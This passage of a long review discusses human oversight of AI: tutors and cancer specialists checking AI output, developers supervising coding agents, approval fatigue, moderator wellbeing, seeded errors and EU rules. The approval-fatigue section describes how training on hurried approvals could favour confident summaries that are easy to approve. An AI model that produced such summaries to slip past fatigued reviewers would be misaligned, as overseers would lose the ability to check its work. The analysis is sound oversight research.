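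The filter was among the most popular changes, but it could weaken checking because tutors used it to find the most stimulating conversations, which may not be the ones where the assistant did the most harm. The researchers did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors found, so they can't show that more interesting work led to better checking.

Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant, for example by seeing how it responded to students. Faas and colleagues warn that such learning, though it makes the work more rewarding, may leave reviewers less able to judge the system independently. Reviewers who learn from the system what a good answer looks like have less basis for noticing its mistakes.

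Before the sharing feature existed, tutors were already passing anonymised conversations to each other through private channels. An employer whose reviewers handle sensitive files has good reason to provide a secure place to discuss them, because reviewers may otherwise find their own.

### A year of AI-assisted cancer treatment planning

A three-month study is too short to show much about the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of cancer specialists at a five-site North American hospital system. The hospitals had just introduced software that proposes how to distribute a radiation dose to destroy the tumour and spare healthy tissue. Specialists reviewed and adjusted each plan.

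The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, eight administrators and seven dosimetrists, who draw up the treatment plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops. In 52 further sessions, clinicians explained their thinking aloud as they worked.

By the hospital's usual measures, the software made planning 15 per cent faster and the plans slightly better. But one dosimetrist, who normally drew up three or four alternatives by hand, often stopped at one or two after seeing the software's plan. This change did not appear in the hospital's figures because quality remained acceptable. A senior oncologist said he less often immediately sensed that something was wrong with a plan.

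By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. In an informal exercise, a couple of dosimetrists planned without the software and took longer than they used to. The dosimetrists had stopped practising before they noticed that they had lost skill, which fits Bainbridge's theory.

This evidence suggests skill loss but doesn't measure it. Ehsan and colleagues give no times for the exercise and had no comparison group. People who worry about getting rusty may judge themselves harshly. Their self-reports are somewhat more credible because other research cited in the paper found that endoscopists became worse at working without AI.

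The effect seemed to depend on experience and the case. Veterans were more likely to know when to distrust the software, and some became more careful with unusual anatomy. Less experienced staff sometimes felt too secure even in complex cases. The researchers worried most about new dosimetrists who had not yet fully learned to plan by hand. Hospitals would have to teach these newcomers the skill before practice could maintain it.

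Some clinicians also lost confidence. One physicist always consulted the software and sometimes felt self-doubt after disagreeing with it. In the heart-sound trial, participants' confidence fell over 40 recordings. The hospital study suggests that confidence can also fall over months in a real job, although the researchers did not track it in the same way. Other clinicians feared becoming "button-pushers" who still had jobs but little use for their training.

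The faster planning made it harder to protect their skills. It let the hospital treat more patients, and one dosimetrist said she would struggle with the caseload without the software. When a participant called for time to practise by hand, an administrator replied that this would be hard to sell now that planning was 15 per cent faster. An employer that wants reviewers to keep practising therefore has to set aside hours for it before using the time the software saves to take on more cases.

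After clinicians raised concerns, the researchers added a display that showed who had changed earlier plans, when and why. Participants said that seeing colleagues override the software made them less inclined to accept its plans automatically. One oncologist said that in one month the display had documented 23 violations of dose limits that the software had missed, and the team used such records to prevent a staff cut.

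These findings are participants' accounts of a tool the researchers introduced, and there was no comparison group working without it. Only clinicians could see the records, which were kept separate from performance measures. That may have been important, because reviewers might be less candid about their reasons if a manager could use the records to rank them.

### Developers who supervise software agents

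The tutors and cancer specialists checked advice or answers. Software developers increasingly supervise agents, AI systems that plan a task and carry it out over many steps, for example by changing code in several files. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about this work in July and August 2025. They interviewed each developer once, for about an hour, so the study describes how developers worked then but can't show how the work changed them.

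The developers did much of their checking in advance. They restricted what the agent could do, worked out a plan with it and split large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched it work, and mostly reviewed the code when it had finished. Even so, several felt they had little control over how the agent operated. One developer, whose agent had been set up by another team, could not choose the underlying model. Developers also found it hard to redirect an agent halfway through a task, and some preferred to stop it and start again.

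Reviewing the finished code was hard because agents produced a great deal of it and developers had only a superficial understanding of code they had not written. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change something as small as a font size. Each correction also created more work, because the agent might have altered other parts of the code while making it, so the developer had to read everything again.

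Repeated checks of this kind are easy to leave out of a staffing plan. If a benefits official spent six minutes checking each file, and had to recheck half of them for another six minutes after the software corrected them, she would spend an average of nine minutes per file.

To keep up, developers assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code worked, and skimmed summaries. In unfamiliar areas, they often trusted the agent because they had no way to contradict it. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another still read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on that developer to know the code.

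Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems right where nobody had time to read everything, but even unavoidable shortcuts can lead people to miss errors, and the interviews don't show how often that happened.

Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All the developers used agents at least weekly, most worked at well-resourced technology firms, and they mostly gave agents small tasks. People who have less expertise or supervise agents on longer tasks may find it harder to keep control. The study did not measure stress or burnout, so its closest evidence of strain is a heavy review load.

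### Approval fatigue

AI agents often stop to ask for permission before they continue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, discuss approval fatigue, in which users who get many such requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. They grant requests so they can get on with their work, just as people with alert fatigue dismiss warnings.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI damages the skills needed to do it. An agent produces more plans, reasoning and actions than its users can follow, so they make quick judgments. Over time they practise less, lose track of what the system is doing and become worse at stepping in. If the developer then treats their approvals as a sign of success and trains the system on them, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to approve, which makes careful checking even less likely.

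The paper presents no new data. It supports the early steps of this argument with research on automation, developers' own accounts and an experiment on essay writing with AI. The paper warns that the training loop could happen but documents no case of it.

Samir Passi co-wrote this paper and two of its sources, the developer and cancer-treatment studies, so the three are less independent than they may appear. The paper cites Ancker and colleagues when it proposes tracking how fatigue changes people's acceptance of AI outputs, but their study of clinical alerts did not measure tiredness.

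One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for users to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions, often as part of a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects on people. This may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people can't do it. The developers had already adapted by splitting up tasks and agreeing plans in advance, although some of their shortcuts were risky.

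Faster approvals alone don't prove fatigue. A developer who has approved the same harmless command a hundred times may have learned that it needs no further thought. An employer could tell experience from inattention only by checking whether she still stops a harmful request that looks much like the harmless ones.

Besides presenting evidence of harm, Mitchell and colleagues recommend measures ranging from breaks to changes in how agents request approval. They drew many of these measures from earlier research and did not test the package on people who supervise agents.

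The tutor study illustrates a dilemma in preventing the training loop. If reviewers' comments change the system immediately, careless or contradictory ones can make it worse. But if someone checks the comments first, reviewers may wait weeks to see any effect and lose interest. An organisation could lessen this problem by promptly telling reviewers which comments it had accepted, even if the system changed later.

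### Burnout and turnover

The most direct claim that reviewing AI output leads people to quit comes from an opinion article, Tate and Yang's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*. They describe an industry panel they held for business students in New Zealand in 2026, and report burnout, low job satisfaction and high turnover among expert reviewers at the organisations they spoke with. They don't say how many organisations there were, how they measured burnout or how many people left. The claim is a reason to investigate, but it provides too little evidence for estimating turnover.

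According to Tate and Yang, a colleague with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, but an expert needs hours to check and correct it. They say the drafter used to do about 80 per cent of the work and the reviewer 20 per cent, and that these shares have now reversed.

A reviewer can do a larger share of the work without working longer hours. Suppose a report once took 40 hours, including eight hours of review. If it now takes ten hours and the reviewer does 80 per cent of the work, she still spends eight hours on it. Her workload grows when colleagues use the time they save to send her more reports. Four times as many would take her 32 hours. Limiting how many reports each reviewer receives might therefore help more than making each one slightly easier to check.

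Tate and Yang also fear that firms will replace experts who resign with junior staff who trust the AI more and approve its work faster. Such a firm's backlog might shrink just as its checks got worse. It would also have fewer people to promote into expert posts if it had stopped hiring juniors because AI could do their work.

Employer surveys add little so far. *The hidden cost of your AI rollout* (Cohen, 2026) reports a Wellhub-sponsored survey of people in charge of staffing. Wellhub sells wellness programmes, and the article's claim that the strongest performers risk burnout because they oversee AI comes from one of its executives. The article does not give the number of respondents, the wording of the questions, or any figures on whether people who oversee AI intend to leave.

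None of the three workplace studies followed people hired to carry out legally required reviews of automated decisions, and none reports how many participants left their jobs. Faas and colleagues describe the hospital and developer studies as notable exceptions in a field of mostly short laboratory experiments. Even the hospital study lasted only a year, and its clinicians had trained for a profession in which checking software is one task among many. A benefits official who checks proposals all day has fewer reasons to stay, and may not start looking for other work until her second or third year.

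## Measures tested to protect reviewers and keep the check real

A remedy has to protect reviewers and keep their checks real, and the obvious remedies do at most one of these. Better interfaces, fewer alerts and higher pay may make the job easier to bear, but nobody has shown that they help reviewers catch more errors. Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the AI's answer is meant to help them catch more errors, but it did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound trial.

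Most other measures take up reviewers' time. The table shows the hypothetical costs of some of them for the national benefits agency from the staffing calculation.

| Measure | Amount | Posts needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 229 |
| Seeded errors | One for every 60 real files | 233 |
| Resilience training | One hour a week | 237 |
| More breaks | Two extra quarter-hours a day | 250 |
| Second reviewer for doubtful cases | A tenth of all files | 252 |
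| Second reviewer for every case | All files | 458 |

### Seeded errors

Airports use a method called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener is then told whether she caught or missed it. The airport learns what share of the planted weapons its screeners find, which it can't learn from an ordinary decision log.

Planted errors might also keep people alert. The best evidence comes from the baggage experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones but also caused more false alarms. An office would have to plant many errors to achieve anything similar. If an official reviews 60 files a day and 1 per cent contain errors, adding one file with a planted error each day would raise the share to only about 2.6 per cent. Reaching 10 per cent would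 take six such files a day and a tenth more staff.

Seeded errors are therefore more useful for measuring detection than for improving it. If an official works 200 days a year and sees one seeded error a day, her detection rate can be measured to within about seven percentage points over a year. After one month the result could be off by 24 points, so monthly rankings of individuals would mostly reflect luck. A month is long enough to measure the detection rate of the whole team.

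Planting errors to test reviewers needs more care when they decide about people than when they screen bags. If an office alters a real applicant's file and the official misses the error, the office could wrongly refuse the applicant. It should instead use invented applicants or copies of closed cases, and block any letters from going out. It should also have someone answer the invented applicant's telephone, because otherwise the most conscientious officials, who ring to check, will be the first to recognise the test.

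Planting errors works for a misread income but not for a prediction, because nobody can plant a wrong risk score for a violent partner without knowing what he would have done. An office also has to include files in which the software is known to be right, or officials could score well by overriding more often.

Planted errors could give the official the feedback that the university tutors lacked, or they could feel like a trap. Which happens probably depends largely on whether her manager uses the results to discipline her or to find out which errors everyone misses.

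### Breaks and rotation

Rest at least partly restores performance in vigilance experiments, but in approval work a break also takes time away from checking. If the agency added two quarter-hour breaks a day without hiring anyone, each file would get 5.5 minutes instead of six. Under Lijo's model of shorter checks, reviewers would then find 47 per cent of errors instead of 50. A slight improvement in attention would make up for that loss. Breaks seem likely to produce that improvement in someone watching a live system, but this is less certain for officials who read files at their own pace.

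How moderators spend their breaks may also matter. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* describes an experiment in which moderators viewed cute or awe-inspiring pictures and videos during breaks. Those with at least two years' experience reported more stress. The experimenters suspected that long exposure to harmful content had reversed the effect of superficially cheerful material. Employers should probably let moderators decide how to spend their breaks.

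Rotation means alternating checking with other work. It should relieve monotony and, if the other work is deciding cases without the software, preserve skill. The support for using it in review jobs is mainly theoretical, and it costs more than it appears to because more people must be trained. If every official spent half her week on checking, the agency would need twice as many trained reviewers for the same hours. With the same turnover rate and three months' training, about 42 people would be in training at any time instead of 21. Each official would also take longer to learn where the software tends to make mistakes.

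### Blurred and grey images

Some employers try to protect moderators by making disturbing images less vivid. Facebook lets its moderators blur images or turn them grey. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods at Flinders University in Australia.

In the first of two experiments, 309 people recruited online judged whether 32 images, most of them disturbing, broke Facebook's rules. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the images unchanged, blurred or in greyscale, and measured their mood and anxiety before and after. Participants then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind uninvited. Neither blurring nor greyscale made a significant difference to mood, anxiety or the number of unwanted memories.

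In the second experiment, 365 people chose their own format, and 255 chose unchanged images. About half of those 255 said they wanted to judge accurately. People who chose blurred or grey images believed this had reduced the impact, but their mood and anxiety changed about as much as everyone else's. They also found their unwanted memories more distressing, perhaps because more sensitive people had chosen the milder formats. An employer who only asked staff whether these formats helped would get a misleading answer.

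One possible explanation is that people imagine the details they can't see. Participants who saw blurred images said they put a lot of effort into doing this. But the researchers could not establish this as the cause because they asked the blur and greyscale groups different questions about it.

Blurring did not seem to make people miss violations. On 14 images that clearly broke the rules, every group averaged between 13.4 and 13.7 correct answers. But this is weak evidence, because the easy task left little room for a difference and the researchers had already excluded anyone who got more than three wrong.

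Earlier studies of blurred or grey images were somewhat more favourable. Lewitzka and colleagues describe an experiment by Das and colleagues in which mock moderators who could adjust the blur with a slider ended in a better mood than those who saw unblurred images. A fixed blur had no such benefit, so control over the image may matter more than the blur itself. In a study by Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan, working moderators saw unchanged images for two weeks, then grey or blurred ones for two more. Positive feelings rose with grey images and fell with blurred ones, which moderators found frustrating to work with. However, Lewitzka and colleagues write elsewhere in their paper that both formats raised positive feelings. Negative feelings did not change. No group kept seeing unchanged images throughout, so anything else that happened in those weeks could have affected the result.

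The Flinders participants saw 32 images once, with no time limit, and very few had ever moderated content. A moderator may see hundreds of images and videos a day for years. Blurring might therefore still help on the job, but an employer can't count it as protection until someone shows that it does. The tool costs little, and moderators who like it could keep it. It is irrelevant to most benefits and credit reviewers.

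### Resilience training without a comparison group

The longest study of support for moderators comes from TaskUs, a company that employs moderators for other firms. Its programme teaches moderators ways to calm themselves and cope with distress. The sessions took place during paid working time, and 80 to 90 per cent of moderators attended. Everyone who wrote the study works for TaskUs, which has an interest in showing that its moderators are well. They state that they did not run the programme and that managers saw no individual answers.

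*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* surveyed 311 moderators between May 2022 and November 2023. The average participant answered the first survey after two months in the job and the last after less than 14, so the study followed participants for about a year on average.

| Average score | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
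| Participants | 311 | 311 | 131 |
| Secondary traumatic stress (10–50) | 21.1 | 21.5 | 21.2 |
| Burnout (10–50) | 17.5 | 18.7 | 18.0 |
| Satisfaction from helping others (10–50) | 44.9 | 43.7 | 43.6 |
| Resilience (0–40) | 35.5 | 34.8 | 34.9 |

Secondary traumatic stress stayed low. Among the 131 people who answered all three surveys, burnout rose by 1.2 points, while resilience and satisfaction from helping others fell slightly. The researchers conclude that people in the programme were not at significant risk of growing distress. But the study had no comparison group, so the scores might have been just as stable without the programme. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological traits that suit the work, which could keep distress low by itself.

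The 180 people missing from the third survey may have left, declined to answer or joined too late, and the researchers don't know how many fall into each group. The published averages imply that their average burnout score rose from about 18.0 to 19.4 by the second survey, while the average for those who stayed in the study rose from 16.9 to 17.7. The third survey's average therefore looks better because the missing people were doing somewhat worse.

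TaskUs could have tested the programme by starting it a few months later at some randomly chosen sites, or by comparing two versions of it, as the researchers suggest. They argue that withholding support from a comparison group would be unethical because moderators are known to be at risk, but that objection would be strong only if the programme were already known to work. The study also did not measure moderators' accuracy, so it can't show whether training affects the quality of their decisions.

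### Fewer readings in breast screening

Unlike the measures described so far, the one tested in the Swedish MASAI trial reduced the amount of checking. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned women to this standard reading or to a process in which AI first scored the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the scans with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The radiologists could see the AI's score and its marks on suspicious areas.

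Radiologists in the AI group had far fewer readings to do and found more cancers. In later results, interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds and include some that radiologists missed, were no more common in the AI group. This evidence is much stronger than that for any other measure here, because the trial was large, randomised and carried out in ordinary screening, and followed the women long enough to discover misses.

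The trial needed fewer readings because fewer scans got a second reader. Two people reading each of 100 scans do 200 readings, but if only the riskiest ten scans get a second reader, the total is 110. The additional cancers detected are harder to explain, since the AI both chose the number of readers and marked suspicious areas, and the trial can't separate the two effects. The trial also didn't measure how tired the radiologists were, and a shorter list with more difficult scans might reduce the strain on them or increase it.

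The method may not suit decisions that a person must review one by one. MASAI removed the second reader for most women, but a person still looked at every scan. The benefits agency has only one reviewer per file, so removing her from the low-risk files would leave them unchecked. A law that requires a person to approve every refusal would forbid that. For remote biometric identification, the AI Act generally requires a second check like the one MASAI dropped.

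The agency could use the same idea in reverse by adding a second reviewer for the most doubtful tenth of its files. That would take 23 more posts, compared with 229 for a second reviewer on every file. But the agency would also need a way to find the errors its reviewers miss, because a wrongly refused applicant may just give up, whereas a missed cancer eventually causes symptoms.

### Staffing and dismissal in the Platform Work Directive

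A reviewer who overrides her employer's software may cost the employer money, and she is more likely to do it if she can't be fired for it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is unusual in offering this protection. It covers companies such as Uber that organise work through apps. Article 10 requires them to have "sufficient human resources" to oversee automated decisions about their workers and evaluate the effects. The people who do this must have the authority to override decisions, and the company may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise disadvantage them for doing their job.

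Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act contain neither rule, except that they require two people to verify biometric matches. A benefits official who overrides many proposals would have to rely on ordinary employment law for protection.

The directive's protection also has gaps. It does not define "sufficient" staffing. The rules on staffing and dismissal apply to people charged with oversight and evaluation, which the company must carry out at least every two years. A separate paragraph requires a human to decide whether to close a worker's account, but it is unclear whether that person has the same protection. If a platform worker presents facts suggesting that the company dismissed him for using his rights, the company must prove it had another reason, but the directive does not expressly extend this rule to reviewers. A company could also reward fast approvals without punishing overrides.

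Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only four met the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported on 3 December in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) found that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by late November, while eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft. 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) names Lithuania as the fourth and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the requirements. Poland, where Uber's risk team reviewed the Dutch drivers' accounts, missed the deadline.

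On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to implement the directive swiftly and fully, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. The Commission can take late states to the EU Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays in implementing the whistle-blower directive. Until a state implements the directive on gig work, a reviewer at a private platform there generally can't enforce the protection against her employer. Human Rights Watch reports that employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the directive.

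It is too early to know whether the rules lead reviewers to override more wrong decisions or stay in the job longer. Because states adopted the rules at different times, researchers could test this by comparing a platform's override rates and reviewer departures in early-adopting and late-adopting states, if the platform planted known errors among the decisions reviewed in both.

### Proving that oversight works before relying on it

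Green would require public agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to publish evidence that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan. Without evidence that oversight works, the agency should assume it will fail.

Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however well people oversee them. For other uses, he would base the software's role on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. A reliable program could largely decide by itself whether an applicant's income is below a fixed limit. Green warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse, as it did in the staffing calculation. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is unreliable, people should decide alone. If only one of these is true, people should still decide, and the agency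 should add software only if tests show that it improves their decisions.

He proposes testing in stages. Researchers would first run quick experiments with ordinary people to find where oversight fails, then repeat them with the officials who will do the work. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring, for instance by checking whether officials override decisions more often for one racial group than another. For the approval stage, he cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 city departments have had to publish a report and get the city council's consent before using surveillance technology.

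The plan moves responsibility from the official to the managers who chose the software, which is an advantage because people readily blame whoever signed the decision. But its experiments would be as short as other laboratory studies, and monitoring overrides would not reveal a later decline in the quality of review unless the agency also knew which decisions were wrong. A city council would also have no say over a bank's credit software.

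### What a compliance test would involve

Regulators will face the same problem when they enforce the AI Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum, considers what regulators would need to test compliance with more than a checklist. In an empirical test, officials work with the system for a set period while researchers count how many errors the officials catch and how many correct outputs they leave alone.

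Langer and colleagues see several difficulties with empirical tests. The tests need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and results from one office may not apply to another. It is unclear whether a company must repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. For some requirements, such as fairness, there is no agreed right answer. Yet without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, because a company can always explain afterwards why its arrangement was the best possible.

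Large deployers have less reason to object to the time testing takes. Suppose 20 officials each spend a week checking 300 files, five of which contain a planted error. With 100 planted errors in total, the deployer could estimate the team's detection rate to within roughly ten percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if some officials catch far more errors than others. The test would take 600 hours, less than the 1,000 hours the benefits agency spends on checking every day. A small firm with two reviewers could not run such a test and would need to rely on results from similar firms using the same software.

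Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first, then an empirical test if the result is unclear. That would save money, but an office where officials rubber-stamp everything could still pass the checklist perfectly. A regulator would do better to choose some deployers for empirical tests at random, regardless of their checklist results.

### A person to hear the case

An applicant may object that all this treats the reviewer only as a way to catch errors. Someone refused housing support may want to explain her situation to a person who can listen and change the decision, even if that person misses most of the software's mistakes. She loses that chance if an agency drops human review because it failed a test.

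Green rejects removing people and leaving algorithms to decide. If oversight fails the test, in most cases he would by default have officials decide without the software, which would give the applicant more human attention than before. He doubts that everyone should have a right to a human decision, but he accepts that a human must make decisions that involve ethical judgment and individual circumstances.

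This reply is weakest for the routine decisions he would largely automate, because a fixed income limit can still cause unforeseen hardship. Having officials decide cases themselves may also be expensive. If each of the agency's 10,000 daily cases took 30 minutes, it would need about 1,150 posts.

An agency can separate hearing applicants from checking decisions. Under Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive, workers can discuss a decision with a contact person with authority to deal with it. They can also request a review, and the platform must answer the request in writing within two weeks. If 5 per cent of the benefits agency's applicants asked for such a conversation and each conversation took an hour, the agency would need 500 hours a day for them, half the time it now uses for six-minute checks for everyone.

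Those applicants would get a real hearing, but people who don't complain would get none, and they may include those least able to object. If the law allowed the agency to stop checking every file, it could use the other 500 hours to review 1,000 randomly chosen uncontested refusals for half an hour each.
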